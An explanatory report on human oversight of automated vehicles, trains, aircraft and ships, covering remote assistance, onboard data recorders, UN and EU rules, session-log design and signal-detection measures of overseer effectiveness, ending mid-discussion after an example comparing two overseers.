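# Human-oversight records and monitoring plans for automated transport systems in service

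## What human oversight means in automated transport, and who provides it

Automated transport covers cars, trucks, trains, aircraft and ships in which software does some or all of the work of a driver, pilot or helmsman. People still watch over most of these systems, help them or stand ready to take control. *Human oversight* here means that a person monitors an automated system in operation, judges what it does and can intervene. An *overseer* is anyone who provides this oversight, whether in the vehicle, in a control room or at a remote desk. On the road, the system is often an *automated driving system* (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, such as inside one mapped city. Operators and authorities keep records of what overseers do because a person can be present and still fail to notice the system's errors or correct them in time.

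Suppose a driverless car stops at a construction site where the traffic cones are in an odd pattern. Its software sends a question about which lane is closed to a worker in an office, perhaps hundreds of miles away. The worker looks at the car's camera feeds and answers, and the car drives on. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), which describes the US robotaxi company's support staff, gives a very similar example.

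A reviewer can judge whether a remote worker answered a car's question correctly if the file contains the question, the images on the worker's screen, the answer, the seconds it took and the car's next movement. These records don't establish that the answer was a real safeguard, because the car might have made the right choice anyway, or the worker might agree with whatever the software proposes and the software happened to be correct this time. The file therefore also needs cases in which the system was wrong, with a count of how many the worker caught, and cases in which the system was right and the worker spoiled the result. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes a case of the second kind. In Austin in January 2026, a remote worker wrongly told a stopped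 Waymo car that it was not facing a school bus with active signals, and the car drove past the bus.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, distinguishes meaningful oversight from effective oversight. Oversight is *meaningful* if the person's involvement improves the system's decisions and is more than a formality. It is *effective* if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm. Job descriptions, training and screen designs can help a company show that oversight is meaningful, but it needs results to show that oversight is effective.

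### The overseers, and what each can see and change

The *supervising driver* sits at the wheel of a car that steers and brakes by itself but needs watching at every moment. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" requires this constant supervision despite its name, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven US companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The driver sees the road directly and can brake, steer or switch the system off. An *override* is a human action that replaces or blocks what the system was doing or proposing. A *disengagement* is any switch from automated to manual operation, whether the human or the system starts it. A system gives no warning of a hazard it has not detected, so the driver may have a second or two, or less, to react. In 2016 a Tesla in Autopilot mode failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the crash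 was fatal. The EDPS cites this case as an example of a system operating beyond what it could reliably interpret.

A *fallback user* also sits in the vehicle, but may do something else until the ADS requests a takeover. This person sees the alert before the traffic. Once in control, the fallback user can do anything a driver can. *Takeover time* runs from the request, or from a visible failure, to the person's first effective control input. *Recovery time* is longer because it runs from the onset of the problem to stable, safe operation, and includes detection and communication as well as the takeover. If nobody responds, the vehicle should try to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state.

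How ready a fallback user must be is still in dispute. In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes to the new UN rules on automated driving, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that indexes UN vehicle-rule documents. Each proposal addresses the concern that a hand on the wheel is weak evidence that a driver has understood the situation. The present text requires contact with the steering wheel, but the proposals would require the user to be in a physical position to operate the controls. A user would count as "suitably engaged" only after responding appropriately to the handover. Films, games and other activities that the car permitted during automated driving would stop when the handover begins. If too little time remained for a handover, the vehicle would go to a minimal risk condition without attempting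 one.

A *remote assistant* gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle from another location while the vehicle keeps driving itself. At Waymo, the assistant sees live feeds from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the feeds. Most exchanges are questions and answers. The assistant can indicate that a lane has closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The software evaluates the advice and may reject it.

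Companies give their staff different powers over automated vehicles. In early 2026, seven of them replied to questions from Senator Markey. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, limits its specialists to information and advice. May Mobility lets its agents approve actions the vehicle proposes that may fall outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, so an agent can authorise something the software would not do alone. Tesla lets its operators change a robotaxi's path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed, and reboot its systems.

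These companies say the vehicle does not need a prompt answer to stay safe. If no specialist replies, an Aurora truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo says requests are answered in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that its cars resolve most of them before anyone has replied.

Remote assistants of Waymo's kind do not monitor the cars, as Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states explicitly. They respond to requests. About 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, which would hardly allow continuous monitoring. By the definition above, an assistant oversees a car only during an exchange, and a car that is wrong but confident may not request one. The EDPS lists the belief that a system will hand over to a human whenever it meets something atypical as a flawed assumption about oversight. According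 to Waymo's letter to Markey, the car asks for help in ambiguous situations even when it could confidently proceed, which provides a second check. This brings more situations to an assistant, but the software still determines which ones are ambiguous.

A *remote driver* steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle from a distance. This person sees the road through cameras and a network connection, and therefore slightly late. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and found no study or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. Tesla allows remote driving only as a last resort: the operator can take control at no more than 2 mph and can then drive at up to 10 mph. Waymo says that it has never used remote driving. It does have a tool with which a specially trained agent can prompt a stopped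 car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, and it reports no use of the tool outside training. Whether that is advice or driving depends on where one draws the line, and the rules are little help so far. The new UN text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. In October 2026 the United Kingdom proposed four categories, which GlobalAutoRegs lists:

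- *remote termination*, which disables an ADS feature until someone lifts the block;
- *remote fleet management*, in which a person observes the vehicles without doing any of the driving;
- *remote assistance*;
- *remote driving*.

Air, rail and sea have older versions of these jobs, and most of what people know about them comes from conventional automation, which follows fixed rules and involves no machine learning. A *pilot* supervising an autopilot sees instruments and warning lights as well as the view outside, and can disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. The pilot may have minutes to sort out a problem at cruising height but only seconds near the ground. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that formal authority over a system is of little use without information about it. The aircraft's MCAS software, a conventional system, adjusted the stabiliser on the tail and sometimes pushed the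 nose down unexpectedly. Pilots were expected to handle whatever MCAS could not, but they had too little information and training to override it reliably, and two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Poor information and training explain the crashes better than over-reliance on automation, which the EDPS cites as a partial cause, because the EDPS also describes the pilots as distrustful of MCAS.

An *air traffic controller* sees the positions, heights and planned routes of many aircraft on a screen but cannot control them directly. The controller radios instructions to the crews, usually with minutes to spare, and the crews carry them out. The *supervisor of a driverless train line* watches a diagram of the line, alarms and camera pictures, and can hold trains at stations, order a stop, cut the power or send staff. The signalling keeps trains apart without human help, so the supervisor seldom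 has to prevent a collision within seconds, although a person on the track may require a response that fast. A *ship's remote operator* works from cameras, radar and an electronic chart, and can change course or speed. Large ships take minutes to turn or stop, so the operator has longer to think than a driver but must see danger much earlier.

### From a record to a change in the system

This report uses four terms in specific senses. A *record* is a stored account of one event or state, covering what the system did, what the person saw, who acted and when. A *metric* is a number calculated from many records by a fixed rule. A *monitoring plan* names the metrics an organisation will watch, the values that should cause concern, and who must do what when a metric reaches those values. An *incident report* is an account that the organisation sends to an authority or to its own safety staff about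 one safety-relevant event, or *occurrence*, which need not involve harm.

When a car asks a remote assistant what traffic cones mean, the car and the remote desk record the question, the images and the answer. Reviewers check a sample of these records against what the cones actually meant and calculate the share of wrong answers. The monitoring plan sets a limit for that share and a response if it is exceeded, such as allowing only retrained staff to answer questions about cones. If a wrong answer sends a car into a closed lane, an incident report follows. Investigators work from the stored record, and their findings may change the software, the wording of the question or the limit in the plan. Parts of this process already exist. Waymo says that it measures its assistants by correctness and handling time, and that it immediately decertifies any assistant who makes a mistake until they complete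 remedial training.

The share of wrong answers doesn't distinguish between accepting wrong outputs and rejecting correct ones, so two further metrics matter for oversight. The *hit rate* is the share of wrong system outputs that the overseer rejects. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that the overseer rejects. An overseer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate but is useless, because they also reject every correct output. A metric becomes a *safety performance indicator* (SPI) when it has a threshold and is used to test whether a particular safety claim still holds in service. These claims are part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If one claim is that "remote assistants correctly identify closed lanes", the share of wrong answers is an obvious indicator for it.

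An organisation keeps this loop running through its *safety management system* (SMS), an audited process for finding hazards, controlling risks, checking that the controls work and correcting those that don't. Nuro, another of the companies that replied to Markey, organises its programme against staff fatigue around four SMS "pillars": policy, risk management, assurance and promotion.

- **Policy** sets the rules and says who answers for them. The companies have not settled on the same ones. Aurora assigns its remote specialists to 12-hour shifts, while at Tesla a shift typically contains 7.5 hours of active work in the seat.
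- **Risk management** looks for what could go wrong, such as attention failing in the eleventh hour, and puts a control in place. Aurora tells its staff to leave the workstation entirely during breaks.
- **Assurance** tests whether the control works. Tesla audits selected sessions every week. Waymo brought in an outside body, TÜV SÜD, in 2025 to check its training and practice, including a visit of several days to a remote-assistance site.
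- **Promotion** covers training and the willingness to speak up. Aurora promises not to retaliate against staff who report that they are tired.

All of this comes from the companies' own descriptions. Their letters show that the procedures exist, but not how many tired assistants the procedures have identified.

### Which rules apply

No single law governs oversight across transport. For road vehicles, the most important new texts come from WP.29, the UN forum that harmonises technical rules for vehicles. At its session of 22–26 June 2026, it adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, both on automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers would have to run an audited safety management system (SMS), monitor and report how their vehicles perform in service, and fit a data storage system for automated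 driving (DSSAD). The DSSAD records on board when the automated system was active, requested a takeover or was overridden. The automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. GlobalAutoRegs lists Regulation 185 as covering passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes and two classes of light vehicle.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the countries that are party to the underlying 1958 agreement. Under the legal notice, it will be adopted and enter into force after six months, on about 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of those countries object. That is later than UN News expected. It had estimated roughly a month, and the trade site Connected Automated Driving repeated the estimate on 8 July in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In early December 2026 the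 objection period is still running, so the text is legally still a draft. Even after adoption, it will not bind a country that has objected or has given notice that it will not apply the rules from the day they enter into force.

Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States and China. It takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into its own rules, and it has no comparable six-month objection period. Its requirements are similar to those of Regulation 185. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists an SMS; virtual, track and road testing; a safety case; and monitoring after deployment. The working party behind both texts has since drafted guidance on applying them and submitted it to WP.29's November session.

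The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, opened a consultation on voluntary guidance on 31 July 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs lists "Remote Assistance and Operational Oversight" as a possible chapter. Comments are due by 31 July 2027. Some states have gone further. For example, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, trains its remote staff to meet a California requirement.

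In the European Union, the human-oversight duties for most automated vehicles come from sector laws rather than from the AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence. A robotaxi maker's duties, for example, are in vehicle-approval law, and a cockpit software maker's are in aviation law. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, confirms that most of the Act's direct duties do not apply to high-risk AI in products under certain sector laws, including those on vehicle approval, rail interoperability, marine equipment and civil aviation. The parts of the Act that still apply are mainly the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, a provision on real-world testing, and a group of articles that amend the sector laws. Several of these articles appear in the European Union's *Final provisions* to the Act. The amendments require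 the Commission to take the high-risk requirements, including human oversight and logging, into account when it writes detailed rules for each sector. The 2026 changes extended that duty to more of the aviation rules but left aviation's existing authorities in charge, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

By contrast, AI that serves as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic is high-risk under the Act itself, as the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page confirms, so the Act imposes duties directly. The category is fairly narrow because it excludes software used only for convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A controller that keeps conflicting traffic signals from turning green together would seem to qualify, while a tool that only predicts journey times would not. The Commission's guidelines on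 this point, which were still a draft when McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* described them, require a system to meet all of the conditions.

Under the European Union's amended timetable, the duties apply to these traffic systems from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk AI in products from 2 August 2028. A system already in service before its date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. Because public authorities run much of Europe's traffic control, this deadline may apply to more of the installed equipment than the exemption does.

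## What vehicles and control rooms record

Using records to change a system starts with what the vehicle or control room stored. Most recorders now in service were designed for vehicles with a driver or crew on board, so they have few provisions for recording what a helper in an office does.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a collision in Santa Monica, California. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving north at 17 mph after dropping off a passenger at an elementary school. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly in front of the Waymo car, which braked, struck her near its right headlight and stopped almost at once. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and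 later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

The car's cameras and a school surveillance camera filmed the approach and the impact. The assistant's part is harder to reconstruct. It began after the impact, so we can't tell from this case whether an overseer would have prevented the collision, but the case does show what a file must contain for someone to check what the assistant saw and did.

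### Crash recorders

The *event data recorder* (EDR) continuously updates a short buffer of data and saves it when a crash crosses a threshold. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) sets the thresholds for cars and vans. The recorder saves the data if the vehicle's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, lengthwise or sideways, or if an airbag, another single-use restraint or an external pedestrian-protection device deploys.

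The recorder stores data such as speed, braking, seat belt use and airbag timing. Its memory must hold at least three events. If an event triggers a restraint or pedestrian-protection device, the recorder locks that event against overwriting. Otherwise, new events can replace old ones, usually the oldest first. National or regional law determines who may retrieve the data.

*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), a summary of work by the research company TRL for the UK government, warns that collisions with pedestrians and cyclists may not trigger an EDR. Rough arithmetic for the Santa Monica collision supports this. If a 2,200 kg car hits a 30 kg child at 17 mph, the impact slows the car by less than 1 km/h. Very hard braking on a dry road slows it by about another 5 km/h in 150 milliseconds. The total is below the UN rule's 8 km/h threshold, so a car that only just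 met the rule would have saved no data unless a restraint or pedestrian device fired.

Event data recorders (EDRs) may get better triggers. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the responsible UN group put off deciding what EDRs in automated vehicles should record and left fire-resistant storage unresolved. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a later proposal by the Netherlands that a successor group, whose first session is scheduled for 30 November, take up both subjects and consider more sensitive triggers.

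Even with a more sensitive trigger, an EDR would not provide a record of oversight. Regulation 160 leaves out audio, video, location, date, time and information about the driver. The data may show that someone pressed the brake pedal just before impact, but not whether the driver had seen a child or was reacting to an alarm. They also don't show what the driver saw on the display or what the system prompted the driver to do. A remote assistant has no pedal, so the EDR records nothing about the assistant.

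California's rules for vehicles in public service, the DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a separate required recorder that captures the status and operation of the automated system's sensors in the 30 seconds before a collision. Under the state's Vehicle Code, it must do this for any collision in autonomous mode with a vehicle, object or person, and the data must be kept in read-only form for three years. The requirement covers even a gentle impact like the one in Santa Monica, but the required recording period ends at impact, before the assistant in that case had done anything.

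### The DSSAD

The DSSAD comes closer to a record of oversight because it shows whether the human or the system was in control. UN Regulation 157, which UNECE wrote for automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads, has a detailed list of what to record. In its 2023 version, a car may activate the lane-keeping system only if the DSSAD is working. The DSSAD then logs:

- each activation of the system;
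- each deactivation, with separate reasons for the off switch and for an override by steering, braking or accelerating;
- each takeover request, and whether it came from a planned event, an unplanned event, a system failure, an unavailable driver, an empty seat or unfastened belt, or the driver's use of the pedals or indicator;
- any reduction or suppression of the driver's input;
- emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions, severe failures and the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a safe stop;
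- some lane changes, mainly those in the 30 seconds before an emergency or a collision.

The entry for suppressed input records that the system weakened or ignored a driver's action, which it may do if it detects that the action would cause an imminent collision. Without this entry, the record would not distinguish a driver who tried to intervene and failed from one who did nothing.

Each entry in the car's log has a reason, a date, a time to the nearest second and the software version. An investigator can therefore establish, for example, that the car requested a takeover and that the driver steered four seconds later. The investigator needs other evidence to determine whether the driver had understood the traffic or was right to steer.

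For driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* adds to the log any request from the vehicle to a *remote intervention operator* and any request or input from that operator. The operator is a person outside the vehicle who may help it but may not drive it. The log also stores the vehicle's GPS position. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, which amended the rules in March 2026, did not change these recording requirements.

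If the Santa Monica car had followed the EU rules, its log would probably contain the start of emergency braking, the detected collision, any request to Novi and the instruction to move. The 911 call would be missing unless it passed through the car. The rules don't require the log to store the pictures the assistant relied on.

Under these rules, a vehicle may not resume normal operation after an accident until its own self-checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that it is in a safe state. A log that records only "safe state confirmed" would therefore not show whether any human had judged the situation.

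UN Regulation 185, still a draft, would require vehicles to store more data. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes time-stamped events, such as activations and fallback responses, and continuous data around a trigger such as a collision, including vehicle motion and sensor information. An April 2026 correction to the draft, included in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. The drafters amended the recording specifications again before the June vote.

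Fourteen seconds of images would cover the girl's run into the road and the car's stop, but would probably end before the assistant had done much. The car's images may also differ from what appeared on a screen in Michigan. What to record after a vehicle has stopped is still an open question. A UK paper from September, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, discusses data recording after a vehicle reaches its minimal risk condition and offers three options for one type of feature once it has left its permitted operating conditions. The minutes after a stop may be the most important for remote assistance, because a stopped car often needs help.

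### What aircraft, ships and trains already store

Older forms of transport have for decades recorded more of what their human operators do, though only alongside conventional automation. An aircraft's *flight data recorder* runs throughout the flight, without needing a crash to trigger it. It keeps at least the last 25 hours of many measurements, including autopilot modes and control positions. The *cockpit voice recorder* captures what the crew said and which alarms sounded. Accident investigators use both, and airlines also download flight data for routine monitoring.

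Many voice recorders keep only the last two hours, although international standards require 25 hours on large aircraft that received their first airworthiness certificate in 2022 or later. After a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, investigators lost the recording of the event because the two-hour recorder kept running on the ground and overwrote it.

A ship's *voyage data recorder* is a better model for a remote desk because it stores the information shown to the officers. For units installed since July 2014, International Maritime Organization standards require a record of bridge conversation, radio traffic, position, and rudder and engine orders, along with a faithful copy of the radar display. An investigator can therefore check whether another ship was visible on the screen, as well as whether the radar could have detected it. The recorder keeps 48 hours of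 data in protected capsules and 30 days on an internal store. The shipowner owns the data, but investigators must have access to it.

On US railways, the lead locomotive of a train that runs faster than 30 mph carries an event recorder with the last 48 hours of speed, throttle and brake data. Newer units also store safety-critical messages that the train-control system sends to the engineer's display and that the engineer must obey.

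These devices would need changes to work for remote operation. If a ship's crew moves ashore, its bridge microphones will record an empty room, while the relevant conversation, alarms and radar display will be in an office.

### The log of a remote-assistance session

SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a voluntary engineering practice, notes that when there is no driver, the automated system may hold the only first-hand record of a collision. A remote assistant who takes part is also a witness, so the assistant's desk needs its own log. None of the road-vehicle rules above covers the whole exchange between the vehicle and the assistant.

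The table lists the fields an outside reviewer would need. The last column applies them to Santa Monica, where the NTSB account gives the order of the assistant's two actions but not their times.

| Field | What it stores | What it would settle in Santa Monica |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | Whether the car, an automatic alert or the assistant opened it | Whether the car alerted Novi, and how soon after the impact |
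| The vehicle's question | Exact wording, the choices on offer and any answer the software suggested | Whether the car proposed the kerb or the assistant thought of it |
| Images shown | The pictures and map on the screen, with the time of capture and of display | Whether the assistant could see the girl, and whether she was clear before the car moved |
| Assistant | Coded identity, role, certifications on that date, time on shift and other open sessions | Whether this person had the certification to handle a collision |
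| Answer | The choice, path or text sent, including corrections | The exact directions to the kerb |
| Outside calls | Who called whom, the start and end times, and any recording | When the 911 call began, and what the assistant reported |
| Time stamps | When each message left one end and reached the other | How long the impact, call and instruction were apart |
| Vehicle's response | Whether it accepted, changed or rejected the answer, and its path and speed afterwards | Whether the car followed the directions, and where it stopped |
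| Software versions | The car's software, the desk's software and the map | Which build of Waymo's fifth-generation system was driving |

With these fields filled in, an investigator could put the morning's events in order: the impact, the alert, the first image on the assistant's screen, the 911 call, the instruction, the car's movement and its stop. A delay between the impact and the alert would suggest a problem in the car or the network. A delay between the first image and the call would be a reason to examine the assistant, the screen or the company's procedure. A long wait before the car moved might not be a fault if the assistant was making sure the girl was clear.

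The log should include any answer the software suggested, because a "yes" alone doesn't show whether the assistant agreed with the software or reached the answer unprompted.

Each image needs two timestamps, one for when the camera captured it and one for when the assistant saw it, because an accurate picture can be out of date. A car at 17 mph moves about 7.6 metres every second. Waymo's assistants can also rewind their camera feeds, so the log must show which moment they were watching when they answered. Saving the car's original video isn't enough, because the picture that reached the desk may have been smaller, more compressed or incomplete. The ship's recorder avoids this problem by copying the display.

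The log should also state what kind of help the assistant gave, because the draft UN text leaves most kinds undefined. "Operator input" could mean an answer to a question in one company's log and a command to move in another's.

The software version shows which program was running, but investigators may need more to reproduce its decision. Japan has raised this concern about "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to choosing a manoeuvre. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the Japanese paper, it is hard to see how such systems decide and to reproduce their behaviour. For these vehicles, it would be sensible to keep the sensor data and the assistant's answer in the form the model received.

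### Clocks, tampering and retention

Novi is three hours ahead of Santa Monica, so records kept in each place's local time would put the 911 call at around 11:30 and the collision at around 8:30. Using universal time removes that gap, but smaller errors remain. The UN lane-keeping rule and the EU rule both allow a time stamp to be off by up to one second in either direction. A desk clock and a car clock that both meet that standard could therefore differ by up to two seconds, enough for the combined records to show an answer before the question it responded to.

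Four time stamps make it possible to estimate the error. Call the moment when the car sends its question *t*₁, by the car's clock. The desk receives it at *t*₂ and replies at *t*₃, both by the desk's clock. The car receives the reply at *t*₄, by its own clock again. Then:

- total network delay = (*t*₄ − *t*₁) − (*t*₃ − *t*₂)
- how far the desk's clock is ahead = [(*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)] / 2

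Suppose the four readings are 0.0, 1.3, 5.3 and 4.4 seconds. Without correction, the reply appears to have reached the car 0.9 seconds before the desk sent it. The formulas give a total network delay of 0.4 seconds and a desk clock that is 1.1 seconds fast. With the desk clock corrected, the reply left the desk at 4.2 seconds and reached the car at 4.4.

The second formula assumes that messages take equally long in both directions. This may be wrong if the question has to wait for images to upload and the answer is a few words of text. The estimate will then be off by half the difference between the two delays, so regular synchronisation with a common time source is still necessary.

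A log is of limited use if its owner can rewrite it. The EU rules require protection against manipulation, including erasure, and the January 2026 draft of the global technical regulation had similar safeguards for the DSSAD, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The draft also called for standard formats and for information from the manufacturer on how to interpret the data. These provisions apply to the vehicle's recorder, whereas the desk's log usually sits on servers controlled by the operator, who may have an interest in what it shows.

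One way to expose changes to a log is to link its entries. The logging software calculates a short digital fingerprint of each entry and includes it in the next one, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. The company regularly lodges the latest fingerprint with someone outside so that it can't rebuild the whole chain without detection. Linking can't show that an entry was true in the first place or reveal an event that nobody logged. Comparing the car's log with the control room's would find some omissions, because every request in one should have a matching entry in the other.

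Retention periods for road vehicle data vary. EU rules let a system overwrite its oldest entries when the memory is full, subject to the law on data availability, and require the manufacturer to document the storage capacity. In the United Kingdom, the approval authority asks makers of lane-keeping systems to state how long the DSSAD keeps its data and how to download it, according to VCA's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. A busy vehicle may fill its memory much sooner than one that is mostly parked, so an investigator can't tell from the storage capacity alone how long the data will remain available.

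After a collision or complaint, the company should immediately freeze the full session log at both ends, as the Alaska Airlines case suggests. It should also keep a random sample of ordinary sessions. If it keeps only the sessions that ended badly, nobody can work out how often assistants get such answers right.

### Privacy and discipline

Vehicle recorders often protect people's privacy by omitting identifying details. When investigators retrieve a driverless vehicle's data together with data from its event data recorder, the EU rules require the date and time to be removed, leaving only the number of seconds relative to the crash trigger. The UN guidance allows a vehicle's display to show when an automated feature was switched on or off, but restricts access to the time stamps to comply with data-protection law, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. These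 limits make sense for a private car, but they make a remote-assistance session harder to investigate. An investigator can't match the car's data to the remote-assistance desk's records without the original times, and will need lawful access to the full log.

The records also reveal much more about the assistant than they would about a driver. A session log can capture every answer, pause and phone call of a working day, and it has to include some information about the assistant because their certification and earlier mistakes are part of the evidence.

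Employers have a reasonable case for using such recordings in discipline. If an assistant invents an answer without looking at the images, the log may be the only proof. The log may also clear an assistant whom the company has blamed for a software fault. US law permits some such use on railways. Railways may use recordings from inside the cab to check that crews follow the operating rules, but not to retaliate against an employee.

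US aviation gives crews more protection. The Federal Aviation Administration does not use cockpit voice recordings to fine pilots or take action against their licences, and many airlines let only a few trusted people link flight data to a named crew. The worry is that people who fear punishment will do what looks good on the record. A remote assistant could easily do this by accepting whatever the software suggests, because a mistake the software also made is easier to excuse than one made alone. This would improve the assistant's disciplinary record but lower the hit rate.

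That risk seems serious enough to keep routine review separate from discipline. Reviewers can do most of their work with coded identities. A separate person can hold the key and release a name when someone needs retraining or when there are signs of deliberate or reckless conduct in the log. Safety measures and discipline will not always be easy to tell apart. Waymo decertifies assistants who make mistakes, which is a safety measure for the company but may feel much like a penalty to an assistant who loses shifts.

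## What shows that an overseer is effective

A correct answer in a session log is weak evidence of oversight, since the software may have been right anyway. If it is right 98 times in 100, someone who clicks "yes" without looking at the pictures will also be right 98 times in 100. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe systems whose design leaves no room for the human's own judgement, so the person is there only to tick a box. They also note that extra review helps when a reviewer slips now and then, but not when reviewers lack the understanding to recognise a certain kind of failure. For example, if two reviewers both misread a school bus's signals, the second will not catch the first one's mistake.

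Evidence that an overseer is effective has to cover whether the person was in a position to catch an error and how often they caught one when the system was wrong.

### Four conditions and the records that bear on them

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs to achieve it. They arrive at four conditions:

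- *Causal power*: the overseer can take an action that really changes the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, which interventions exist and what each would lead to.
- *Self-control*: the overseer can choose an action and carry it through, which takes sustained attention as well as a clear head.
- *Fitting intentions*: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests proper weight.

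On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold to a sufficient degree. "Sufficient" is deliberately vague because jobs differ. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone checking an admissions tool may only need the power to disregard its recommendation.

Sterz and colleagues don't prescribe records for each condition, but some follow fairly directly from the definitions.

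| Condition | A record that would support it | A record that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Tests in which the overseer's command changed the vehicle's movement in time | Correct commands that the software ignored, or that arrived after the vehicle had acted |
| Epistemic access | The images on the screen, and correct answers when a trainer asks what the vehicle will do next | A hazard outside every camera's view, or an assistant who can't explain an answer |
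| Self-control | A hit rate that holds steady through the shift | Long glances at a phone, or a hit rate that drops in the last hours |
| Fitting intentions | Rejections of wrong outputs even when rejecting means extra work | A drop in justified rejections after the company introduces a bonus for speed |

An overseer's causal power is easy to overestimate from a job description. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to influence the system, such as a broken stop button. Waymo's software may reject an assistant's advice, which can be sensible because the car may have more recent information. But the company then needs to count how often the software rejected correct advice.

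Intentions are the hardest of the four to document. Sterz and colleagues point out that having to justify decisions may make people more careful, but someone who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output through. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and job-design research, links self-control to stimulating tasks and autonomy. It suggests that a motivating job makes good intentions more likely, though it can't rule out bad ones.

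In an example from Sterz and colleagues' paper, oversight of a fleet of autonomous vehicles fails if watching it is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The overseer could have a working stop button, good training and good intentions, and still miss an error. Checking the four conditions can explain why an overseer should succeed or fail, but finding out whether they do requires counting the errors they catch and miss.

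### Hits, false alarms and the threshold for rejecting

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat monitoring as a *signal detection* task, using a theory from research on perception. An overseer picks up cues that something is wrong, such as a lane on the map that doesn't match the cones in the picture. Correct outputs sometimes look odd too, and wrong ones sometimes look fine. The overseer rejects an output once it seems suspicious enough.

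An overseer's results depend on two separate things, *sensitivity* and the *response criterion*. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The response criterion is how much suspicion it takes before they reject an output. A nervous overseer and a perceptive one may both catch many errors, but the nervous one will also reject many correct outputs.

In the simplest version of the theory, the overseer's suspicion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for correct outputs and *d′* for wrong ones. The overseer rejects any output that raises suspicion above a threshold *t*. *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate, and *z*(*p*) is the point on the standard bell curve with a proportion *p* of the area to its left. So *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.9) is about 1.28 and *z*(0.05) is about −1.64.

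The false-alarm rate is the part of the "correct" curve above *t*, which gives *t* = −*z*(*F*). The hit rate is the part of the "wrong" curve above *t*, which gives *z*(*H*) = *d′* − *t*. Combining the two:

- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- criterion: *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

The criterion is the threshold measured from the midpoint between the two curves. A positive value means the overseer leans towards accepting outputs. A *d′* of zero means they reject wrong and correct outputs at the same rate, which is no better than rejecting outputs at random.

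Now take two overseers who each judge 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Criterion, *c* | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
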